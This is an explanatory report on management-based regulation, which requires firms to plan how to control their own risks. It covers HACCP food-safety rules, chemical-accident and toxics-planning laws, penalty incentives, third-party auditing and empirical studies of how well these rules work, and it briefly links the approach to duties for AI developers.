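# Management-based regulation and risk-management duties for AI developers

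## What management-based regulation is and when it suits a problem

Management-based regulation requires firms to analyse the risks their work creates and plan how to control them, but lets the firms choose the controls. Meat packers, chemical plants and railways have long operated under such rules, and AI laws now place similar duties on developers. The approach had no settled name and little theory until Coglianese and Lazer supplied both in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They wanted to know what a regulator can do when it can neither prescribe the right technology nor measure the result.

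Scholars had mostly described regulation as a choice between two instruments. Technology-based regulation prescribes particular equipment, methods or actions. Performance-based regulation sets a result that firms must reach or avoid and lets them choose how. If factory workers breathe a harmful solvent, a technology-based rule might require a certain kind of extractor fan, while a performance-based rule would cap the solvent's concentration in the air and let the owner decide how to stay under it. Coglianese and Lazer do not think pollution taxes and tradeable permits avoid the difficulty of measuring performance, because a government that runs them usually still has to measure what each firm emits.

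### Planning, acting and output

Their classification sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity to which they apply. A firm plans what it will do, acts on the plan, and produces outputs. Some outputs are goods that it sells. Others, such as pollution, accidents or illness, affect the public, and a regulator ultimately wants to change these social outputs. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, because better analysis should lead to better conduct and so to less harm. Technology-based rules apply at the acting stage, and performance-based rules at the output stage.

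A duty to plan depends on more steps to reduce harm than the other two instruments do. A limit on chimney emissions bears on the harm directly, whereas a duty to plan works only if the firm's analysis is honest, its plan is sound and its staff act on it. Regulators therefore tend to specify what a plan must contain, typically: the hazards, the measures against them, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, staff training, and some way to evaluate and improve the whole. Some regulators also insist on approving plans in advance or on audits by outsiders, while others require neither.

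Earlier writers had called much the same approach "enforced self-regulation" or "mandated self-regulation". *Management-Based Regulation*, a later chapter by Coglianese and Starobin (2020), lists "meta-means regulation" and "process standards" among its keywords.

Private bodies also use this technique, but Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reserve the term "regulation" for government requirements. Ford's requirement that its suppliers obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, was a private mandate. When a public agency rewards good management without requiring it, Coglianese and Nash call this an incentive.

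Rules that only require firms to disclose information are a borderline case of management-based regulation, and Coglianese and Lazer classify them by purpose. If legislators want to inform shoppers or neighbours, disclosure is the goal, and the regulator must still choose an instrument for achieving it, such as specifying an exact label. If legislators want managers to notice their own accident rates or emissions and act on them, the rule is an elementary form of management-based regulation, because planning begins with gathering information. The full form also requires firms to develop plans and procedures based on what they find.

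### Food safety: HACCP

The best-developed example is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system food firms use to find and control hazards at set points in production. For most of the twentieth century, US inspectors judged meat by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required versions of it for seafood and later for juice.

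The National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), which advises the federal food agencies, shows how this works in its *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), using frozen cooked beef patties as the running example. A team from the plant first draws a flow diagram of production and walks the line to check it. The team then does a hazard analysis, listing everything that could make the food dangerous at each step and judging each hazard by the severity and likelihood of harm. Raw beef can carry *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli*, and undercooked ground beef has caused outbreaks, so the team includes these bacteria in the plan.

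Next the team looks for critical control points, the steps where the plant can apply a control that is essential to prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. For patties, cooking is such a step. Each point needs a critical limit, a measurable value that separates safe operation from unsafe. In the example, the team concludes that the meat needs to be cooked at the equivalent of 155 °F (about 68 °C) for 16 seconds.

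Two plants in the guide show this flexibility by setting different limits to reach the same degree of cooking. One sets limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed, and the thickness and composition of the patties. The other sets limits on the patty's internal temperature and holding time, which it checks as the food leaves the oven.

Monitoring means taking those measurements on a schedule, continuously where possible. NACMCF advises against relying on microbial tests at this stage, because results arrive late and a plant would need very many samples to detect low levels of contamination reliably. Dairies similarly judge pasteurised milk by the time and temperature of heating, without searching each batch for surviving bacteria.

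The binding version for meat and poultry is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). If a reading breaches a critical limit, the plant must find and remove the cause, bring the control point back under control, take steps to prevent a recurrence, and keep harmful product off the market. The plan must set out these corrective actions in advance and name who is responsible for them. The plant must separately verify the plan, first by showing that it can control the hazards, and then by continuing to calibrate instruments, observe its own monitoring and review its records. It must reassess the plan at least once a year, and whenever a change in ingredients, methods, volume or staff could affect the hazard analysis.

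Employees record actual times and temperatures as they measure them, along with the date and their initials, and the plant reviews these records before it ships the product. USDA inspectors may read and copy all of the records. They do not approve plans beforehand. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant that lacks an adequate plan or does not operate as the rules require risks having its products classed as adulterated, the legal category for food that must not enter commerce.

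HACCP rules combine management-based regulation with performance standards. USDA requires critical limits to meet any performance standard that applies to the product. FDA's 2001 rule on fruit and vegetable juice required processors to achieve a "5-log" reduction in the relevant pathogen, which means cutting its numbers by a factor of 100,000, but let them choose how. Coglianese and Lazer treat their three instruments as ideal types that regulators combine in practice, and suggest that a regulator can choose an instrument separately for each part of a problem.

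### Chemical accidents and toxic chemicals

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and US regulators began to look for new ways to prevent chemical disasters. Congress ordered a rule on the subject in 1990, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issued it in 1992. The rule's stated aim was to protect employees by preventing accidents with highly hazardous chemicals or limiting their consequences (OSHA 1992).

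The standard, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers sites that hold such chemicals above set quantities. Its central requirement is a process hazard analysis, in which a team works out what could go wrong in each process and what would follow if the safeguards failed. Firms may choose from several established methods, such as a series of "what if" questions or a fault tree, which traces a failure back through the combinations of events that could cause it. They may also use an appropriate equivalent. At least one team member must have experience with the process being analyzed. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. It must also write operating procedures for everything from start-up to emergency shutdown and certify every year that they are current.

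The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with a companion rule to protect people outside the facility. According to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule Overview*, a facility must assess worst-case and alternative releases, give its accident history for the past five years, run a prevention programme and prepare an emergency response. It must submit its risk management plan to the agency and renew it every five years. The rule's requirements overlap enough with OSHA's that the agencies let a firm satisfy both with one management system.

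The rule now applies to about 11,500 facilities, and its details remain in dispute. In a March 2026 fact sheet, *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*, EPA proposed to withdraw or soften most of the accident-prevention requirements it had added in 2024, including third-party audits and a requirement that refineries and chemical makers evaluate safer technologies. Facilities would still have to analyse their hazards and prepare a plan.

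Massachusetts took a lighter approach to pollution. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace how those chemicals move through the plant and to write a plan for using less of them. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, and the firm must send a planning report to the state, but it does not have to carry out the plan. The law also treats plans as proprietary and keeps them from the public, so neighbours cannot press firms to follow them. Legislators hoped that some firms, once they had to look, would find reductions they wanted to make anyway.

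### The two-by-two test

A regulator choosing among these instruments has to pay for research, drafting, monitoring and enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer argue that if all of this were free, any instrument would work, because government could write an endlessly detailed technology rule, balance every requirement and update the rule with each invention. Since it is not free, the choice depends on which kind of knowledge government can get cheaply, and they reduce this choice to two questions.

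One factor is how much it costs the government to measure social outputs, either directly or through a close proxy. For instance, regulators can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. Where measurement is cheap, performance-based regulation can work, and it is generally better than prescribing technology because firms can look for the least expensive way to comply.

The other factor is how heterogeneous the firms are, which covers both differences between firms and change over time. A sector of near-identical firms would still count as heterogeneous if its technology changed quickly. Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, government can study the process once and prescribe a good solution for all of them. As firms diverge, the same prescription costs some more than it is worth and is too lax for others. It can also discourage firms from looking for better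 solutions.

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Government can measure social outputs cheaply** | Technology-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| **Measurement is costly or impossible** | Technology-based | Management-based |

The older instruments both fail in the bottom right-hand cell, because government cannot enforce a result it cannot observe or write one prescription for plants that have little in common. It may still be able to set criteria for planning and hold firms to them, provided that it understands in general terms what it wants to achieve.

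Coglianese and Lazer state openly that the test assumes firms can generally work out how to reach a social goal more easily than government can. Firms know their machinery, their staff and how a given step tends to go wrong. FDA relied on this reasoning for juice, observing that no two processors have the same incoming materials, technique and facilities, even when their products are comparable. The agency had considered more frequent inspection and mandatory pasteurisation, which would have been a technology-based rule. It rejected inspection as the main safeguard partly because relying on it would shift responsibility for safety from the processor to the agency.

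However, a firm that knows how to reduce a risk may have no reason to pay for it or to tell anyone. Another firm may never have looked for ways to reduce its risks. Searching for improvements costs money, and a manager who expects little private gain will not search, even where a search would have found changes that benefit both the firm and the public. A duty to plan forces the firm to search, but whether it acts on what it finds depends on the penalties it faces.

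Of the three programmes, food safety fits the bottom right-hand cell closely. Laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has to ship, contamination varies even within a single lot, and USDA's plants handle everything from uncooked ground beef to meat-topped pizza. Chemical safety also fits. Accidents are so rare that a plant's clean record is weak evidence of its safety, and no laboratory test exists for careful handling. Coglianese and Lazer infer that chemical facilities vary partly from the range of industries and processes involved, and partly from the number of facilities, since OSHA's standard alone covered more than 25,000 when they wrote. The second reason is weak, because 25,000 identical petrol stations would be a homogeneous sector, but the first holds without it.

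TURA is the awkward case because the article itself gives factory emissions as an example of an output that government may be able to measure, and Massachusetts publishes figures for toxic emissions. The state could not easily know the best way for each plant to use fewer chemicals. That is a good argument against prescribing technology, but it does not rule out performance-based regulation.

Coglianese and Lazer say that the test holds "all other things being equal", so it was not meant to settle such cases mechanically. They allow that management-based regulation might be justified outside its cell, because compulsory good management could sometimes do better than any available technology, even in a homogeneous sector. Choosing an instrument therefore requires a concrete analysis of how each one would affect the problem. They also set aside whether the regulation is worth having at all,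 since a rule's costs can exceed its benefits even when it achieves its goal.

A harder difficulty arises even where management-based regulation suits the problem. A government that knows too little to write a technology or performance standard still lacks that knowledge when a firm submits its plan, so an inspector who could not have said how the plant should run may struggle to tell whether the plan is any good.

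## How penalties and oversight shape what firms plan and do

An inspector's ignorance matters less when the firm would study its risks well anyway. A firm that expects this work to save money needs little supervision, but one that expects it only to cost money has reason to do it badly or not at all. Coglianese and Lazer model these incentives to determine when government must require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both.

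### The two-stage model

A firm in the model first decides whether to plan, at a known cost Cp. If it does not plan, it faces an expected penalty P1, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. If it does plan, it learns M, its net payoff from carrying out the plan. M covers only the firm's own costs and benefits, so a measure that would greatly help the public can still have a negative M. The firm then decides whether to carry out the plan and get M, or shelve it and face a separate expected penalty, P2.

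Since the firm cannot know M in advance, it uses the expected value, E(M), to decide whether to plan. Without government pressure, it can shelve any plan that would lose money, so E(M) is the probability of finding a profitable plan multiplied by that plan's profit.

The firm will therefore plan if E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1, and will act on the plan if M is greater than −P2. Without penalties, both thresholds are zero, so the signs of E(M) − Cp and M show which mandates the government needs.

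| | M is positive: acting on the plan pays | M is negative: acting on the plan loses money |
|---|---|---|
| **E(M) − Cp is positive: planning looks worthwhile** | A. No mandate | C. Implementation mandate |
| **E(M) − Cp is negative: planning looks wasteful** | B. Planning mandate (TURA) | D. Both mandates (HACCP) |

When firms benefit from both planning and acting on their plans, they regulate themselves. The European Commission's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme is based on this idea. Its guidelines are voluntary, on the theory that pollution is often a sign of inefficient production. But some firms may join mainly for the publicity and change little.

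Requiring a firm to plan is enough when a plan would pay for itself but the firm expects too little gain to make one voluntarily. TURA relies on such cases, because it requires firms to plan but not to act on their plans. Government can also subsidise planning, for example through free training, instead of penalising firms that fail to plan. Fairly crude checks may suffice, such as whether the firm hired people with the right training and studied the causes of its hazards, because a firm that has done the planning will want to use the results.

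Other firms plan in the hope of savings and then find that the most useful measures would cost them money. An implementation mandate would make these firms act on what they have learned. But a firm that expects the mandate will lower its estimate of E(M), because it can no longer shelve a plan that would lose money, and it may decide not to plan at all. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that an implementation mandate needs at least some planning requirements alongside it, if only to keep the firm's analysis visible.

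HACCP requires firms both to plan and to carry out their plans. Investigators struggle to trace contaminated food to a particular plant, so the plant bears only part of the cost of the illness it causes and gains too little from doing either. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation, and regulators have the most to do in it. If the agency cannot judge the plans, firms will write ones that minimise their own costs. If it can judge the plans but not whether firms follow them, firms will not carry out the expensive parts.

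The classification is easier to apply in hindsight because nobody knows M until the firm has planned. Legislators also usually have to choose one rule for all firms, even though a single industry may contain firms in all four cells.

The dispute over EPA's 2024 rule on chemical accidents shows how much money can depend on that choice. The rule required some refineries and chemical plants to analyse safer technologies, assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable, and carry out at least one protective measure. They included plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant and plants with a recent accident. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes cutting the rule back, puts the annual cost of the initial analyses at about $18.5 million, the practicability assessments at $27 million and the implementation at $168.7 million. Firms had until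 May 2027 to comply.

The proposal would drop the implementation duty and keep the analysis requirement only for new processes, on the grounds that firms can adopt safer technology most easily at the design stage. EPA made a similar argument in 1995, citing industry comments that designers often did such analyses already. Where they do, a planning mandate limited to new processes applies to firms that would have planned anyway.

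### A worked example

Coglianese and Lazer give an example of how forced implementation can discourage planning. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing profitable. The expected gain before planning costs, E(M), is then $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls by $200,000 to minus $100,000. The firm now prefers not to plan, so the public also loses the improvement that would have paid for itself.

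They stop there, but extending their example with a planning cost of $50,000 shows how large the penalties must be.

| The firm's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Do not plan | −P1 |
| Plan honestly and act on the results | $100,000 − $200,000 − $50,000 = −$150,000 |
| Plan, but leave out the costly hazard | $100,000 − $50,000 = $50,000 |

If the firm must choose between an honest plan and none, it will plan only if P1 exceeds $150,000. Once it has found the costly hazard, it will pay for the fix only if P2 exceeds $2 million. These are expected penalties, so the actual fines must be larger. If the regulator catches one in five plans that firms fail to carry out, the fine must exceed $10 million.

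The P1 needed to make a firm plan also depends on P2. Suppose P2 were only $500,000. A firm that found the costly hazard would pay the penalty and skip the fix. Because the firm has only a 10% chance of finding the hazard, this would lower the value of planning by $50,000. Honest planning would break even, so almost any P1 would make the firm plan, but the public would get an analysis without the fix. Raising P2 enough to secure the fix makes planning less attractive, so P1 has to rise too.

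A firm that can leave the costly hazard out of its plan does better still, because it avoids an expected loss of $200,000 and keeps its chance of the saving. P1 does not deter the firm, because it has produced a plan, and neither does P2, because it carries out everything in the plan. Only a penalty for the omission would deter the firm, and the expected penalty would have to exceed $2 million when the firm finds the hazard. With a 5% chance that the omission is discovered, the fine would have to exceed $40 million.

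Regulators therefore need to inspect the analysis as well as the plan, and they need staff who can tell whether the plan follows from the analysis. Coglianese and Lazer suggest punishing firms that falsify data, protecting whistleblowers, and measuring some of the data independently.

Regulators rely on firms' expertise in large part because inspectors would miss some hazards, but those are also the hazards a firm can most safely omit. It can do so without lying, by not looking closely or not writing things down. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to document dangers, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which argues for making AI developers keep records that outsiders can examine. US authorities have tried to reassure firms that they will generally not use environmental audit documents against them. This makes it safer for firms to look for problems, but the authorities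 give up evidence they might need in an enforcement case.

Coglianese and Nash report a concern that some firms will escape a planning rule by cutting their use of a chemical to just below the level at which the rule applies, without much reducing the overall risk.

### How specific the criteria should be

Inspectors need a standard to judge plans against before they can penalise a firm for a poor one. TURA's standard is loose. Firms must evaluate "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs", and the state's regulations add little more than a duty to show "good faith and reasonable effort". EPA's risk management rule is much more detailed. It lists eight topics that a firm's operating procedures must cover and requires refresher training at least every three years.

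When criteria are loose, neither the firm nor the inspector may know what counts as "appropriate". Enforcement can become arbitrary, and an inspector who has grown too close to a firm can interpret the criteria in its favour. Coglianese and Nash add that a firm that has completed all the formalities may fare better than one that has done more to reduce pollution. Detailed criteria make poor plans easier to recognise, which raises P1. They also tend to raise Cp, and if they are too detailed, they remove the flexibility that justified management-based regulation.

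Some agencies compromise by writing general rules and publishing detailed, non-binding guidance. FDA's seafood guide, for example, describes controls that the agency would probably accept. A processor may use others if it shows scientifically that they are adequate. To avoid an argument, however, firms may treat the guidance as binding and so lose in practice the freedom that the rule gives them.

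### Approval, filing or later review

A regulator can require approval before a firm uses its plan, keep the plan on file without approving it, or look at it only during an inspection or after an accident. Coglianese and Lazer list four factors that bear on the choice: the clarity of the planning criteria, the need for transparency, the value of helping firms to plan, and the government's resources.

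Early involvement by the agency helps when the criteria for an acceptable plan can't be set in advance, because the agency and the firm can work them out case by case. It may also make it harder for firms to obscure data or treat planning as a formality when they have reason to do so. An agency that has seen the same management problems at many sites can also give the firm free advice, which is most useful where the firm will profit from a good plan.

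Approving plans in advance adds to the agency's work, because it must still inspect sites later. With enough sites, the agency can't afford to do both. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada approved fish processors' HACCP plans in advance and the United States did not, which they attributed to the FDA's smaller resources. Approvals also go out of date when an industry changes quickly, which is one of the conditions that favour management-based regulation. A firm must then either wait for a new approval or work under a plan that no longer fits the plant.

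### Records, inspections and private auditors

However an agency handles approval, it needs a way to find out what happens when its inspectors are absent. HACCP rules require such full records for this reason. Records of what a firm considered and rejected are particularly useful for checking its analysis. EPA's 2024 rule required firms to document any declined recommendation about gaps between current safety codes and those used in a process's original design, and to share this information with people nearby on request. EPA now proposes to end both requirements.

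How often inspectors should visit depends on what they need to check. Refrigeration equipment stays in place, so occasional visits are enough. Clean work surfaces may need almost constant supervision, because staff may clean them only when an inspector is present. The size of the firm also matters, since a large meat plant can justify a resident inspector and a small fish processor cannot. Between visits, the agency has to trust the firm's own records. Sharlene Lassiter, a critic of HACCP whom Coglianese and Lazer cite, warned in 1997 that firms have little reason not to falsify these records, particularly without protection for whistleblowers.

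Private auditors can stretch a small agency's resources. They can specialise in one type of plant and spread the cost of learning about it over many clients. Even voluntary audits can help, because the agency can concentrate its own inspections on the firms that declined one. But the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient. The agency must judge whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

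The strongest evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire auditors to measure their emissions during three visits a year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. Under the normal system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Audits often cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. This happened despite existing safeguards: an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

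For half the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had an independent agency repeat a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants then cut their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

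The same pattern appears in private supply chains. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' compliance with codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and when the team had visited that supplier before. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment's. In a review summarised on Harvard's D3 website, Short and Toffel add that auditors tend to be more lenient when they face more competition or can sell the client other services.

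The remedy used in Gujarat may be harder to apply to management plans. Auditors there measured pollution, and a second measurement can expose a false reading. If an auditor approves a careless hazard analysis, a second expert can only offer a different opinion.

Coglianese and Nash describe a proposal by Howard Kunreuther, Shelley Metzenbaum and Peter Schmeidler to combine compulsory insurance with inspections by insurers. Firms would pay for the inspections through their premiums, and insurers have their own reason to prevent accidents. But they have no such reason to prevent harms that nobody can trace to their clients, so the idea suits explosions better than food poisoning. Kunreuther and his colleagues recommended pilot studies before wider use.

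In 2024, EPA added a requirement for outside audits at facilities that had reported an accident. According to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health professionals, the agency's proposal would either abolish the requirement or limit it to facilities with two accidents in five years and perhaps end it later. An audit required only after an accident cannot help prevent that accident, and the narrower rule would delay the audit until a facility had a second one.

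### Adding technology or performance standards

Regulators can also add a fixed requirement that does not depend on the firm's own analysis. Coglianese and Nash summarise a conference where many participants thought that the largest environmental improvements need heavy capital spending. These participants doubted that planning duties alone would lead firms to spend that much, and thought technology or performance standards were needed to force the investment.

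In addition to enforcing its HACCP rule, USDA tests meat for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* against performance standards. The tests give the agency some evidence about results that does not come from the plant's own paperwork. But in 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded USDA's legal authority, partly because it measured contamination that was already on the raw meat when the processor received it.

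EPA's 2024 rule came closer to a technology standard. The higher-risk plants had to adopt at least one practicable "passive" measure, such as a dike or blast wall that works without power or human action, or an equally protective combination of other measures. An inspector can check that a blast wall exists more easily than whether a hazard analysis is sound. But the plant still had to assess which measures were practicable, so a firm could try to avoid the expense by showing that costly measures were impracticable. EPA now cites the difficulty of judging practicability as one reason for removing that assessment.

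## What studies found in food, chemicals and pollution

Early compliance with HACCP was poor. In 2000 and 2001 USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. Most fish processors' plans still violated FDA's rule three years after the programme began. Coglianese and Lazer take these figures from two reports by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

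The hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 of the 44 plants. An analysis could be incomplete because a firm left out hazards that are expensive to control or because a small plant had no microbiologist, and the figures don't show which. The 47 plants were slightly less than 1% of those USDA inspects. If the agency picked plants it already suspected, the failure rate overstates the problem across the industry.

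USDA had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. With a backlog that long, firms either keep an old plan or operate for years under a new one that nobody has checked. Inspectors also failed to record repeat violations consistently, partly because USDA had no uniform criteria for identifying them. Coglianese and Lazer think repeat violations are harder to identify under management-based regulation, since each plant has its own plan and violates it in different ways.

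FDA inspectors looked at plans but saw little of the work. They visited each fish processor once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so they could check only paperwork.

These figures measure how well firms met the planning rules. They don't show whether food became safer, because a plant with a flawed plan may still cook its beef patties properly.

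### Before and after the rules

Coglianese and Lazer also collected what was then known about the results of management-based regulation. All the figures improved, but each improvement has plausible causes other than the regulation.

| Programme | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP for meat and poultry | *Salmonella* down about 10 to 60% from the baseline, depending on the product | USDA also tested meat against *Salmonella* limits |
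| HACCP generally | Illness from seven bacteria down 23% between 1996 and 2001 | The figure covers illness from all foods |
| Chemical accident rules | Damage claims down 40% between 1987 and 1997 | The period starts five years before OSHA's rule |
| TURA | Toxics use down 41% between 1990 and 1999, and toxic emissions down 87% | Emissions also fell faster than average in nearby states without such laws |

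The damage claims are the weakest of this evidence. If claims fell steadily over the decade, half of the drop came before OSHA issued its rule, and EPA issued its rule only a year before the period ended. Coglianese and Lazer add that people generally accept that the two rules improved safety practices, and that industry and unions both supported them. This is opinion about practices rather than a measure of accidents.

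Massachusetts claimed only that TURA was at least partly responsible for the results it reported. Coglianese and Lazer call the data a limited estimate of before-and-after effects, with no control for anything else that changed. To estimate the rule's effect more reliably, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without it.

### Planning laws in 14 states

One way to estimate a planning law's effect is to compare firms under the law with firms outside it over the same years. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that, like TURA, required factories to plan how to control toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. This kind of comparison removes the influence of a recession or new technology that affects all plants alike.

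Plants under the planning laws cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to use source reduction, which means preventing waste rather than treating it, for instance by switching to a less toxic solvent. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a review of regulatory instruments, puts Bennear's estimate of the effect at 30%. Coglianese and Nash describe related work in which she found that regulated plants cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

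According to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, the difference between the two groups had disappeared once the laws had been in force for six years. The regulated plants may have made the cheap improvements that their first plans identified, then treated later plans as a formality and lost their gains. The gap would also have closed if the other plants caught up, in which case the laws brought improvements forward by several years and the regulated plants kept them. Bennear's comparison measures only the gap between the groups, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

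Her data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of releases that plants report themselves. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900. Its recorded releases can then fall to zero, although it uses only 2% less of the chemical. If planning laws lead plants to cut their use to just below the threshold, the data will overstate reductions more for regulated plants than for others, and comparing the two groups will not remove the error.

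Bennear therefore also tested whether regulated plants reported fewer chemicals, though she highlights the larger falls in releases and the extra source reduction. The source reduction is some evidence that plants changed what they did, but plants report that themselves as well. She returned to the problem the next year in *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008), which used Massachusetts data to estimate how much reporting thresholds distort the conclusions people draw from such databases.

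Even so, her 2007 study comes closest to testing planning by itself, because laws like TURA do not require a plant to reach a particular result. Some states did set state-wide goals for cutting toxic releases or hazardous waste, but with no penalty for missing them. A more serious problem is that a state that required plans could also offer firms technical help, in which case differences between states may reflect the help as well as the planning.

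### Help, fees and reporting penalties

Linda Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, studied the effects of six types of state pollution-prevention programme: technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Her results show what else might have been reducing pollution in the same years and how far the release data can be trusted, but they cannot show whether planning duties work, because none of the six types is a duty to plan.

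Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed 6,486 plants that reported to the federal inventory every year from 1988 to 2003. Because states adopted their programmes at different times, they could compare plants in states that already had a programme with plants in states that did not yet have one. State programmes reduced average releases by 11 to 15%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each state had adopted its programme a year earlier, and found no effect at the false date.

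The effect depended heavily on the type of programme. Technical assistance, such as hotlines and site visits, cut releases by about 20%, but only for chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not regulate. Penalties for failing to report lowered reported releases by about 23%, almost entirely among chemicals regulated under the Act, whose releases regulators can check more easily.

Filing fees raised reported releases by almost 22%. A fee is unlikely to make a factory pollute more, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011), an earlier version of the study, suggests that plants changed their reports and not necessarily their emissions. The fees came with extra scrutiny, and a plant that expects scrutiny is safer overreporting than underreporting. Regulators have little or no ability to verify most of the figures.

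This also matters for planning laws. A plant that has to trace its chemicals for the first time may discover releases it had never counted. Its reported pollution would then rise as its management improved, and a study based on those reports would understate the law's benefits.

Bui and Kapon also report results less favourable to the programmes. In states that adopted a programme after 1990, they found no statistically significant effect. They estimated a fall of about 9%, but the margin of error included both a large fall and a substantial rise, so this is weak evidence either way. In the 11 states with numerical reduction goals, total releases rose by 16.5% after adoption. The rise disappears when they exclude chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act, and they suspect that it reflects other regulation and the small number of states.

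Bui and Kapon's explanation for the late adopters is that knowledge had already reached them. Releases fell as more plants in the same industry in other states gained access to technical help or outreach. Being in the same industry mattered much more than being nearby, and the effect was largest in the states that adopted late. If planning laws spread knowledge in the same way, unregulated plants would have caught up with regulated ones, closing the gap Bennear found without regulated plants slipping back. This is a guess, since Bui and Kapon did not study planning laws, but their findings make catching up a more plausible explanation for the six-year fade.

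### Juice, and the problem of combined rules

In food safety, *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) measures illness directly, using federal records of foodborne illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one. Minor and Parrett estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and that its benefits compare favourably with its costs.

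The estimate assumes that, without the rule, juice-related illness would have followed the same trend as the comparison group. That assumption is hard to meet because outbreaks are irregular. One bad outbreak shortly before a rule takes effect can make the rule look more effective than it is.

A larger problem for judging the effect of planning is that Minor and Parrett's figure combines the effects of a management-based rule and a performance standard, and does not show how much each contributed. The juice rule required the 5-log cut in pathogens as well as a hazard analysis. A processor that installed a pasteuriser to meet that standard would have prevented illness even if its hazard analysis were worthless. The same problem applies to the fall in *Salmonella* in meat.

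The juice study supports the combination of a planning duty and a pathogen standard, but it can't separate their effects. The plans may have contributed, since a standard gives a firm a target and a hazard analysis may be how the firm works out where in its process to meet it. To measure each effect, a researcher would need some processors with a planning duty and no pathogen standard, or a standard that took effect at a different time from the planning duty.

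### Willing and unwilling firms

Coglianese and Nash summarise several other studies from the conference they organised. Most examine private mandates or voluntary programmes rather than management-based regulation in the strict sense, but they are relevant to whether firms that adopt a management system under pressure benefit much from it.

Robert Kagan and his colleagues studied pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They sorted managers into types ranging from "true believers", who looked for improvements beyond what the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even the law. Mills with more committed managers polluted less, other things being equal. But a committed manager is likely to adopt a good management system and also to cut pollution for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the system itself helps. A law that requires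 the system may not make managers more committed. One consultant at the conference said that companies that want to manage themselves well get better results from these systems than companies that adopt them under pressure.

Richard Andrews and his colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Managers at facilities that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at facilities without a system. The researchers found no significant difference in other aspects of environmental performance. Managers were rating their own facilities, so the reported improvements may be overstated.

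Jason Scott Johnston's study of metal finishers came closer to finding no effect. About 300 firms joined a voluntary EPA programme and could show that they had reduced their environmental impact since 1992. But many of the improvements came before the programme started in 1998. Johnston concluded that the programme itself had a limited effect at best, although it did spread information about preventing pollution.

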